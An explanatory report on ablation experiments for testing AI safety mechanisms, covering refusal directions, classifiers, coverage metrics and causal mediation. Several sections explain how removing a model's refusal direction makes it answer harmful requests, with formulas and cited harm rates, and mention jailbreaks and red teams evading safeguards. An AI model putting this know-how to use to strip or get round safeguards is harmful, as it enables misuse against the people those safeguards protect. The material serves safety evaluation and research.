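# Whole-mechanism and per-pathway ablation in verifying AI safety mechanisms

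## The question an ablation is asked to answer

An ablation is an experiment on an AI system in which a researcher switches off one part, or overwrites its activity with something uninformative, and measures what changes. Neuroscientists reason in the same way when they conclude that an ability depended on a brain region because damage to that region took the ability away. In AI safety, the part is often a safety mechanism, meaning anything in or around a model that serves to prevent harmful output. If harmful output rises sharply once the mechanism is off, researchers and developers take this as evidence that the mechanism works. It is less clear whether the same rise can show that the mechanism protects against every way the system could cause harm, because that depends on what the researcher removed and how they counted the results.

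Suppose an evaluator tests a chat model with 200 harmful requests about malware, weapons, hate speech, fraud and dangerous pathogens. The model answers 6 and refuses the rest. The evaluator then disables refusal, sends the same requests again and gets 170 answers. The evaluator concludes from this that refusal covers every kind of harm in the test.

The experiment showed that refusal prevented most of the harmful answers on this mixture of requests. But the counts don't fully support the evaluator's conclusion. The evaluator assumes that the six answers are spread across the topics, but all six may concern fraud, which may account for only eight of the 200 requests. The evaluator also assumes that refusal was at work on every topic, but on some of them the model may not know enough to give a harmful answer.

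Published experiments often have the same outline. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in each of 13 open chat models a single component of the internal activity whose removal stops the model from refusing harmful instructions. Their conclusion was about how models refuse, not how much harm refusal covers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, carried out the same kind of removal on the open model OLMo-3. The refusal rate fell to zero, but the intact model had refused only 25% of the test requests.

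### The parts of a model and its safeguards

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each position in the text. A stack of layers then updates this vector. In slightly simplified notation from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the update at layer *l* is

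zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ is the residual stream after the layer, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention and mₗ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP works only on what is already at the position. After the last layer the model turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Since each layer only adds to the stream, a signal written at layer 3 can reach layer 30 directly.

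Attention divides further into heads, small units that each retrieve information separately. Llama-3, one of the models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all.

Safety mechanisms take several forms. Safety training is the part of a model's later training that teaches it to avoid harmful output, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Its most visible result is refusal, where the model declines a request. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer reveals, chosen knowledge. A classifier is usually a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier that can reject a request before the assistant sees it and an output classifier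 that reviews the request and answer together. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) Developers increasingly stack such mechanisms so that the failure of one is not enough to let harm through. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

To ablate a model component, a researcher replaces its activation *a* with another value *ã* while the model runs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) writes the result as M(x | do(a = ã)), the output of model M on input x when the researcher forces *a* to equal *ã*. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, random noise, the component's average activation, or the component's activation on a different input. Using a value from another run or another model is also called activation patching.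 For example, a researcher might record an activation while the model processes a harmless request, insert it while the model processes a harmful one, and check whether the refusal disappears. If it does, the original activation carried something the refusal depended on.

Other mechanisms need different methods of ablation. An evaluator can simply switch off a classifier that runs outside the model. Safety training can't be switched off, so the evaluator needs a second model for comparison. One example is the "pre-mitigation" assistant in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, which its developer trains to answer every request.

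### Harmful routes and internal paths

The word "pathway" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. In risk management, a pathway is a route to harm in the world outside the model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a risk scenario as an ordered series of events that leads from one hazard to a concrete harm, with the points marked where a barrier may hold or fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes risk pathway modelling as a step-by-step map from the source of a risk to its end. Clymer and colleagues narrow the broad category of cyber offence to a more specific pathway, writing a computer virus.

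Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, use the word "pathway" differently. When Miller and colleagues describe an ablation as deleting causal pathways, they mean chains of components that carry a signal from input to output. Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* that two chat models represent harm and refusal as separate sets of features, and that the harm features causally affect the refusal features. In this simple case, the pathway runs from the words of the request, through the harm features, to the refusal.

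This report distinguishes harmful routes from internal paths. A *harmful route* is a way a model can come to produce a harmful output, described from outside the model by harm category, language, form of question or chain of steps. An *internal path* is a chain of components inside the model that carries a signal from input to output.

A single route may depend on many paths. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified several functionally independent directions in the models' internal activity that drive refusal, so a request on one topic may trigger refusal in more than one way. In the layout above, a signal at each layer can go through the attention, through the MLP or past both. With 32 layers, that gives 3³², or nearly two quadrillion, possible paths, even without counting heads or text positions separately. Miller and colleagues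 point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they left path-by-path tests out of their experiments.

One mechanism also sometimes serves many pathways. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model relies on to write one type of harmful answer, such as malware, and set them to zero, removing at most about 0.001% of the model's parameters. Harmful answers on other topics, including hate speech, physical harm and adult content, also became much less frequent or less usable. These weights produce harmful answers, so the finding does not directly concern a safeguard. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides comparable evidence for refusal itself. It reports a core of internal features common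 to many types of refusal, along with a long tail of features particular to one or a few types.

An evaluator therefore cannot work out the list of routes from the list of paths, or the reverse. Cutting one path might raise harm on ten routes, or it might change nothing because another path carries the same signal.

### What to remove and how to score it

In every ablation test of a safety mechanism, the researcher must choose whether to remove the whole mechanism or only part of it. The researcher must also choose whether to score the results as a single rate across all requests or as a separate rate for each route.

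Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, switched off parts of a refusal mechanism and measured the effect on each route to refusal separately. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features that researchers can switch off individually. They picked 250 features that were more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, and another 250 that were more active on "self-reference" requests, such as a demand to see the model's hidden instructions. The intact model refused every request of both kinds. With the harm features off, it refused 55% of the harmful requests and still refused 100% of the self-reference ones. With the self-reference features off, it refused 35% of the self-reference requests and 95% of the harmful ones. Each figure comes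 from only 10 to 20 prompts, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The table gives one example for each combination.

| | One pooled score | A score for each route |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole mechanism removed** | Arditi and colleagues disable refusal and test the model on a mixed set of harmful instructions | Joad and colleagues remove a safety refusal direction and count refusals for each type of request |
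| **Part removed** | *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*: some attention heads off, one overall harmfulness rate | Khindkar and Povarova switch off 250 features and count refusals for harmful and self-reference requests separately |

In the attention-head experiment, switching off even a moderate number of heads raised the harmfulness rate substantially. The researchers stopped at 200 heads because the output became very short or incoherent at about that point. The result establishes that safety depended on those heads, but nobody can tell from a single pooled rate whether they matter for all harmful requests or only for the kinds most common in the test set.

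Calling an ablation "whole" is also partly a claim that the removed component is the entire mechanism, and that claim can be wrong. Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction (a direction in the residual stream whose removal makes a model refuse less) from safety-related prompts and removed it. Refusals on safety topics collapsed, but roughly 30 to 50% of refusals remained for four other types of request, including incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Only scoring the types separately would have shown that the direction did not account for all refusals. The remaining refusals were mostly of harmless requests, so they reveal no gap in safety. The figures also fit poorly with a pooled test in the same paper, in which removing a safety direction turned only 1.8 to 14.1% of refused harmful prompts into non-refusals, depending on the model.

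### Coverage

For a route *r*, the residual harm rate h_on(r) is the share of attempts that end in harmful output while the mechanism is on, and h_off(r) is the share while it is off. The mechanism *covers* the route if h_on(r) is below a stated limit because of the mechanism. In the simplest case, h_off(r) is above the limit, so the evaluator can see directly that the mechanism is responsible.

The definition makes it possible to separate three claims that the evaluator with the 200 requests ran together:

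- **The mechanism matters.** Over some mixture of requests, harmful output is more frequent with the mechanism off than on.
- **The mechanism matters on this route.** h_off(r) is higher than h_on(r).
- **Harm on this route is rare.** h_on(r) is below the limit.

Removing a whole mechanism and pooling the scores supports only the claim that the mechanism matters. To show that it matters on a given route, the evaluator has to score that route separately. Determining whether harm on the route is rare requires no ablation, only enough attempts on the intact system.

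Whether harm is rare on a route and whether refusal reduces it are separate questions. If the model answered six of the eight fraud requests with refusal on and all eight with refusal off, refusal may make some difference to fraud, but a residual harm rate of 75% is not rare. If the model gives no useful answer to any of the pathogen requests, with or without refusal, because it lacks the knowledge, harm on that route is rare but refusal is not the reason. This matters because a later model with the same safety training and more knowledge of biology might answer them.

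Stacked safeguards complicate the part of the definition about what keeps the harm rate low. If an output classifier blocks everything that refusal would have stopped, disabling refusal does not change the harm rate, so refusal appears to have no effect even though it would suffice on its own. Similar compensation can happen inside a model. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated. An unchanged score after ablation is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one.

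The score also has to measure harm. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, the drop in self-reference refusals from 100% to 35% overstates the loss of protection. When a language model graded how far the answers complied, the average barely moved. The responses mostly changed in how they declined. At the start, 65% were formal refusals and 35% were evasions. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were evasions and 10% were neither. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer).

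An evaluator cannot get the limit or the list of routes from an ablation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, ideally with the threat actors they have in mind, and only then gather evidence on the safeguards, combined or one by one. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes separate claims that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one named pathway, and that the test requests represent what users would ask for on that pathway. Both claims have to be supported by threat modelling, in which experts work out how somebody could cause the harm. If the experts miss a route, it gets no score, whichever part of the mechanism the evaluator removes.

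## What removing a whole mechanism measures

When an evaluator switches off a whole mechanism and reports a single change in the harm rate, that figure is a weighted average over the routes in the test. Let w(r) be route *r*'s share of the test prompts, so that the shares add up to 1. The pooled effect is then

E = Σ w(r) × [h_off(r) − h_on(r)]

where the sum runs over every route in the test. E is 0 when the mechanism makes no difference on average. It reaches 1 only if every attempt yields harmful output with the mechanism off and no attempt does with it on.

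### An open route inside a good score

Consider a test with ten routes and equal numbers of prompts on each. With the mechanism off, the model produces harmful output on 90% of attempts, whichever the route. With the mechanism on, the rate falls to 2% on nine routes but stays at 90% on the tenth, perhaps because those requests are in a language that the safety training left out. The nine covered routes each show a difference of 88 percentage points and the tenth shows none, so

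E = 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.792

or 79.2 points. Full coverage would have given 88. If the open route makes up only 1% of the prompts, E is 87.1 points, less than one point short of full coverage. A mechanism that let through 2.9% of attempts on every route would produce the same figure, so the evaluator can't tell from E whether the shortfall is one open route or a slightly leaky mechanism.

Whoever assembles the test sets the weights, which may not match how often people attempt each route or how much damage it could do. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, but 94% of the high-priority ones. A sample with a larger share of low-priority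 conversations would have lowered the overall figure without any change in the detector.

Some evaluators go further and pool whole benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also considers whether models answer harmless requests. It involves no ablation. A single number makes models easy to compare, but two models with quite different weaknesses could get the same score.

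A test mix that matches real use is better than an arbitrary one, and the safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires its request set to match real use. E then estimates the average protection across users' actual requests, but a rarely used route can still be completely unprotected.

### How much of the test an open route can occupy

A large E does limit how many of the prompts can lie on routes where the mechanism does nothing. Call their share *u*. These routes add nothing to E, and no other route can add more than its own weight, because a harm rate can't rise by more than 1. It follows that

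E ≤ 1 − u, and therefore u ≤ 1 − E

If the evaluator also knows that the harm rate with the mechanism off is 0.90 on every route, no route can add more than 0.90 times its weight. The bound tightens to

u ≤ 1 − E/0.90

For the ten-route example the figures are as follows.

| Share of prompts on the open route | E | Pooled harm rate, mechanism on | Bound 1 − E | Bound 1 − E/0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
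| 10% | 79.2 points | 10.8% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 87.1 points | 2.9% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| No open route | 88.0 points | 2.0% | 12.0% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the mechanism covers all ten routes. But an evaluator who sees only the pooled figures can't rule out that a route with 2.2% of the prompts is completely open, since the mechanism might work perfectly on all the others.

A route can also fail without being completely open. Suppose a route fails when its harm rate is 5% or higher, and the pooled rate with the mechanism on is 2%. Up to 40% of the prompts could then lie on failing routes, if those routes had a rate of exactly 5% and the others produced no harmful output. In general, routes at or above a limit L can hold at most P/L of the prompts, where P is the pooled harm rate with the mechanism on. This bound doesn't depend on the harm rate with the mechanism off, so the evaluator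 learns about failing routes from testing the intact system. The ablation adds only that the mechanism is responsible for the overall reduction in harm.

The evaluator with the 200 requests can apply the first bound. The model answered 6 requests with refusal on and 170 with refusal off, so E is 164/200, or 82 points, and at most 18% of the test, or 36 requests, can lie on routes where refusal makes no difference. If the model also answered the first 6 requests with refusal off, those 36 consist of 6 that it answered in both states and 30 that it answered in neither. The 6 are evidence of a gap, while the 30 may concern topics where there is nothing for refusal to block, but the pooled effect counts both groups the same way.

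All of this applies only to routes in the test. A missing route has a weight of zero, so its harm rate could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing E or any of the bounds. Adding more prompts of the same kinds makes the estimate of E more precise but leaves the missing route's weight at zero. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June 2026, their method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A test set built from the misuse those other methods caught would have left out such cases.

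### Four possible results on one route

Scoring each route separately removes the averaging problem and gives one of four results for each route. "Low" means below the stated limit, and "high" means above it.

| | Mechanism off: low harm rate | Mechanism off: high harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism on: low harm rate** | Harm is rare, but the reason is unknown | The mechanism covers the route |
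| **Mechanism on: high harm rate** | The ablation or the scoring is suspect | The route is not covered |

Developers hope for a low harm rate with the mechanism on and a high one with it off, but this result holds only for the attempts the testers made. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so testing the protected model gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by measuring effort. Each member of their red team (people hired to evade the safeguards) produces a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent, because a residual harm rate that is 2% after an hour of attempts could be much higher after a month.

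If the rates are high both with and without the mechanism, the mechanism does not cover the route, though it may still help a little. In the fraud example, refusal stopped two of eight requests.

Low rates in both states are harder to interpret. The test may be weak, for example because the requests are so vague that even a full answer helps nobody. The model may lack the necessary knowledge, as in the pathogen example. A second safeguard may also have stopped the harmful output, in which case the evaluator has to switch off both to see what either was doing. Sometimes the mechanism was not fully off. Bowen and colleagues found that in Meta's cybersecurity evaluation CyberSecEval 3, models that Meta described as "without guardrails" kept refusing requests.

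Bowen and colleagues classify models by whether the unprotected version has dangerous capabilities and whether the protected version refuses consistently. Two of their four scenarios, an incapable model with strong refusal and an incapable model with weak refusal, look identical in the table above because neither model produces usable harmful output. But if refusal is weak, the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable successor. An evaluator has to count refusals as well as harmful answers to tell the two scenarios apart.

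This also affects which safety argument a developer can make. If the model is incapable, the developer can argue from that inability and needs no safeguard. Clymer and colleagues instead describe a hypothetical developer who first confirms, through tests of dangerous capabilities, that the assistant without safeguards would give real help on the route in question. A low harm rate counts in favour of the safeguards only after that confirmation.

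If harm is more frequent with the mechanism on than off, the first explanations to consider are chance, when there are few prompts, and damage from the ablation, since a model that can no longer write coherent text will score as harmless. Bowen and colleagues ask for the unprotected version to be at least as capable as the protected one on uncontroversial topics, which an evaluator can check with ordinary tasks. In the pooled sum, a route with more harm when the mechanism is on counts negatively and offsets real protection on other routes.

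For safety training, the "off" state is a separate "helpful-only" model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that evaluators also need such models to test for dangerous capabilities, because ordinary models often refuse the questions. Bowen and colleagues note that a developer may train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case someone has to make the helpful-only version separately. The two models may then differ in more than safety, and E includes those other differences.

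Bowen and colleagues reviewed published safety reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without protections. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the most complete. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the protected version.

### Total, direct and path-specific effects

A whole-mechanism test merges information in two ways: it averages over routes, and it adds up everything the mechanism does inside the model. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, has exact terms for the second. It divides a cause's effect among the intermediate variables, or mediators, that carry it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used this approach to study gender bias in language models, treating the models' components as mediators.

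Imagine that safety training creates an internal signal that marks a request as harmful. The signal makes the model refuse, and it also makes the wording vaguer in any answer that the model does give. As a diagram:

safety training → harm signal → refusal → harmful output

safety training → harm signal → vague wording → harmful output

Suppose that on one route the harm rate is 2% with both refusal and vague wording in place. It is 30% without refusal, 5% without vague wording and 90% without either. (These numbers are invented.)

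Let P[Y(on)] be the probability of harmful output with safety training, and P[Y(off)] the probability without it. The *total effect* of removing the training is

TE = P[Y(off)] − P[Y(on)]

which is 90 − 2 = 88 points. It is what a whole-mechanism ablation measures on a single route, and the pooled effect E is its weighted average over all routes. McGrath and colleagues show that ablating a single component inside a transformer also measures a total effect, that of the component, because the consequences spread through all the later layers before anyone looks at the output.

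Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), defined two narrower quantities. Let Z stand for refusal, Z(on) for what it does in the safety-trained model and Z(off) for what it does in the model without that training. The *natural direct effect* is the change in harmful output when the training goes but refusal stays as it was:

NDE = P[Y(off, Z(on))] − P[Y(on)]

The *natural indirect effect* is the change when the training stays but refusal behaves as it would without it:

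NIE = P[Y(on, Z(off))] − P[Y(on)]

The direct effect covers everything that doesn't go through refusal, including the vague wording. In the example, the NDE is 5 − 2 = 3 points and the NIE is 30 − 2 = 28 points. Their sum is 31 points, far below the total effect of 88.

Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Pearl proved that direct and indirect effects simply add up in linear systems, where each variable contributes in fixed proportion regardless of the others. In general the relation is

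TE(on→off) = NDE(on→off) − NIE(off→on)

The last term is the effect of adding only refusal to the model without safety training, which lowers the harm rate from 90% to 5%, a change of −85 points. The sum now works, since 3 + 85 = 88. Removing refusal from the protected model therefore raises the harm rate by 28 points, while adding it to the unprotected model lowers the rate by 85. The two figures differ because vague wording prevents much of the same harm that refusal would. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) says the effects are not guaranteed to add up and calls this a potential shortcoming for neural networks, which are not linear.

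*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) splits a total effect among four paths so that the parts add up. It switches the paths over one after another, each time starting from where the last step ended. In the example, removing refusal first accounts for 28 points and removing vague wording afterwards accounts for 60. In the reverse order, vague wording accounts for 3 points and refusal for 85. Both pairs sum to 88, but a statement such as "refusal provides a third of the protection" depends on the order the evaluator chose.

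A *path-specific effect* generalises these ideas to any selected path. Pearl defines it by letting a change travel along the chosen arrows of the diagram while all the other arrows transmit the values they had before the change. With H for the harm signal, R for refusal and V for vague wording, the effect through refusal is

P[Y(R(H(off)), V(H(on)))] − P[Y(R(H(on)), V(H(on)))]

Only refusal receives the altered harm signal. Vague wording receives the original one. The result is again 28 points.

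This formula requires the harm signal to take two values at once, a problem that arises in many fields. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate it with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and the drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The calculation would then have to use the pneumonia patients would have with AZT for its effect on survival, and the pneumonia they would have without AZT for its effect on antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness* and proved that its presence means controlled experiments can't in general determine the path-specific effect.

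They contrast this with headaches, another side effect of AZT, for which patients take painkillers. In their diagram, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. No variable has to take its value under AZT along one path and its value without AZT along another, so experiments can determine the effect.

Researchers who study language models have an advantage over those who study patients. They can run the same model on the same request as often as they like, and, as McGrath and colleagues observe, they know its whole causal structure down to the individual parameter. They can record the harm signal in one run and pass it to the refusal components in another, while the components responsible for wording still receive the original signal. This method is called path patching, and *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes it as similar to mediation analysis, with the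 intervention confined to one path.

An evaluator can't fairly test the same person with a system's classifier off and then on. Someone who has spent a week attacking the system with the classifier off can't forget what they learned before attacking it with the classifier on. The evaluator therefore needs two groups of testers and can compare only their averages.

Paths matter for coverage because a protective path may work on some routes but not others. A request for a working program leaves little room for a vague answer, so on that route the model in the example would depend almost entirely on refusal. The total effect could still be 88 points, the same as on a route with two layers of protection. An evaluator who knew only the total effects would have no reason to expect the routes to respond differently if refusal later weakened.

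### When every route passes through the removed part

An evaluator learns much more about coverage from a whole-mechanism test when they already know that every route passes through the removed part. The harm signal in the diagram is such a bottleneck, since both refusal and vague wording depend on it. Avin and colleagues formalize this with the rule that blocking all the arrows that leave a variable has the same effect as blocking all the arrows that enter it. Removing the harm signal therefore removes everything that safety training achieves in the example.

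A bottleneck is still not enough for coverage. An input classifier that checks every request is a bottleneck by construction. If it recognises requests for malware in English but not in Swahili, the Swahili requests pass through it like all the others, and the model answers them. Let d(r) be the fraction of otherwise harmful attempts on route *r* that the part blocks. Then

h_on(r) = [1 − d(r)] × h_off(r)

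If h_off(r) is 0.90 and the limit is 5%, d(r) must be above 94.4% on every route. All routes pass through the part, but that does not determine how large d(r) is. To infer coverage from a pooled score, the evaluator also needs a reason to think the part blocks about the same fraction on every route.

Sometimes the design of the system provides a reason to expect the same result on untested routes. Suppose that every harmful route in question requires an AI agent to send data over the internet. A gate outside the model refuses all outgoing connections, whatever they contain, so it cannot treat one topic or language differently from another. If a test confirms that data gets out with the gate open but not with it closed, the evaluator can reasonably extend the result to untested routes that need the same connection.

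Safeguards that respond to content give no such assurance, so the evaluator has to look at how the safeguard behaves on each route. For a classifier, this can be a simple count of how often it flags requests of each kind. That count is already a separate score for each route, though it takes less work than grading complete answers.

Bottlenecks are hard to find inside a transformer because signals in the residual stream can bypass any single attention head or MLP. The complete residual stream at one layer, across all positions in the text, is a bottleneck, but replacing it with zeros would disable the whole model. A useful ablation target must be small enough that removing it leaves the model's other abilities intact, and every refusal must depend on it.

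An extreme enough pooled result can itself be evidence of such a target. An average of zero means every route in the test is at zero. Reblitz-Richardson found a zero refusal rate in OLMo-3 after the removal, so every refusal in that test, on whatever topic, depended on the removed component. Most of the requests, though, had not triggered a refusal even before the removal.

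## Removing refusal as a whole

Researchers usually disable refusal by *directional ablation*, in which they find a refusal direction in the residual stream and delete only that direction. This eliminates almost all refusals in some models, and the experiment looks like a clean whole-mechanism test. Other models still refuse many requests, so the researcher has removed only part of the mechanism.

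### How directional ablation works

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by running each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the residual stream over each set and took the difference:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing d by its own length gives r, a vector of length 1. For any activation x, the dot product x·r is the amount of x that lies along r. Ablation subtracts that amount:

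x′ = x − (x·r)r

A real residual stream has thousands of numbers at each position, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (6, 5) on harmful prompts and (3, 1) on harmless ones. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8). A request with the activation x = (5, 5) has x·r = 7, and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6). This vector has a dot product of zero with r, and the part of x at right angles to r is unchanged.

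The harmless average in this example also has a nonzero component along r, since (3, 1)·r = 2.6. Ablation sets this component to zero for both harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. Zero may be an unusual value for either kind, so the researcher also has to check that the model still handles ordinary tasks.

The reverse test adds the direction instead:

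x′ = x + αr

where α sets the amount. If the model now refuses harmless requests, the direction can produce refusal as well as being necessary for it. This guards against one misreading of the ablation, since a model might also stop refusing because the researcher had broken something it needs for any sensible answer.

Neither test establishes that r represents only refusal. The contrast between harmful and harmless prompts captures whatever differs between the two sets, including the model's recognition of harm. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Researchers call the result of either procedure the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the directions for harm and refusal nearly coincide at the end of the instruction, with a cosine similarity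 of 0.977 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). He attributes this largely to overlap between the prompts used to find the two directions, and gives more weight to a later position, inside the model's written reasoning, where the similarity was 0.49.

### The size of the effect

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They removed each model's refusal direction, then gave the model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Refusals fell sharply in every model, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Removing the direction changed scores little on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, except for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, where scores dropped. The researchers presented the work as evidence that such a direction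 exists. They cautioned that their method of finding it was probably not the best one and that the result might not hold for other models.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* repeats the measurement on seven models, six of them newer, and gives the harm rate with and without the direction. A judge model graded the answers. The table contains five of the seven models and two of the three test sets.

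| Model | JailbreakBench, intact | JailbreakBench, ablated | SORRY-Bench, intact | SORRY-Bench, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3% | 79.1% | 7.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 79.7% | 14.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4% | 53.1% | 9.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% | 69.2% | 22.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9% | 76.2% | 17.9% | 69.6% |

These effects are large but depend heavily on the test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the same ablation gives a pooled effect E of 60 points on JailbreakBench and 40 on SORRY-Bench. Most of the gap arises because the intact model already gives harmful answers to nearly a quarter of SORRY-Bench prompts. Under the bound u ≤ 1 − E, up to 60% of SORRY-Bench prompts could take routes where the removed direction makes no difference.

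The smallest Qwen model reaches only 53% on JailbreakBench after ablation. When the researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount of a different direction, the rate on the same instructions rose to 65%. At least 12 points of the shortfall were therefore due to the method, not to the model knowing too little to answer, and the 53% figure underestimated what the model would do without refusal.

### More than one direction

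Wollschläger and colleagues found that second direction by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. They started with a random vector and made many small changes to it, each reducing a measure of error. The error was low if removing the vector made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. Ablating the resulting directions was about as effective as ablating the difference between averages and had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the new method and to 52.8 with the older one.

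They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A *concept cone* consists of every vector that one can build by adding up a few basis vectors b₁ to b_N in non-negative amounts:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis vectors are at right angles to each other. Each direction in a refusal cone passes both the removal test and the addition test on its own. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, and in the Qwen family this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller models.

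A cone with five basis vectors doesn't prove that the model has five separate ways to refuse, because directions at right angles can still affect each other across layers. Suppose that v and r are at right angles, and that an activation contains 2 units of v and 3 of r. Deleting v leaves the 3 units of r unchanged. But if a later layer adds 4 units of r whenever v is present, r grows to 7 in the intact model and stays at 3 after the ablation. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction between the ordinary refusal direction and another at right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

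They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every layer *l* in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in those layers. Because the comparison covers later layers too, it detects indirect influence of the kind in the example.

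The researchers found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing random directions, though the effect shrank with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, they also removed the independent directions together. The harm rate rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from removing the ordinary direction. Removing several ordinary directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal. If each part had been a complete backup for the others, removing one would have changed nothing, as can happen with whole layers.

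The search can't show that it has found all of refusal. Its examples of harmful answers came from models without the ordinary refusal direction, so it may favor mechanisms similar to the one researchers already knew. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target answers throughout may have limited the variety of directions, and that other regions may exist. The directions also depend on the choice of prompts. When Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, the similarities between directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

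### Models that keep refusing

Reblitz-Richardson removed a single direction from three chat models and tested them on harmful requests not used to find it. Refusals fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1. An evaluator who assumed that the ablation had removed all of refusal in Llama-3.1 would attribute the model's remaining safe behavior to some other mechanism or to an inability to do harm.

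The Llama-3.1 ablation was incomplete, and it was also too broad because it affected more than refusal. The model's accuracy on 48 moral-judgement questions fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of matched size left it at about 75%. Accuracy had already dropped at half strength, when the refusal rate was still 90%.

A further experiment on OLMo-3 shows how a pooled score can hide changes. In the first test, Reblitz-Richardson had edited the direction out of the model's weights, but here he removed it from the activations at one layer while the model ran. Of 100 harmful requests, the model refused 33 that it had answered before and answered 17 that it had refused. The pooled refusal rate rose by 16 points, although half of the decisions changed. Five random directions of the same size changed none, so ordinary disturbance is unlikely to explain the changes.

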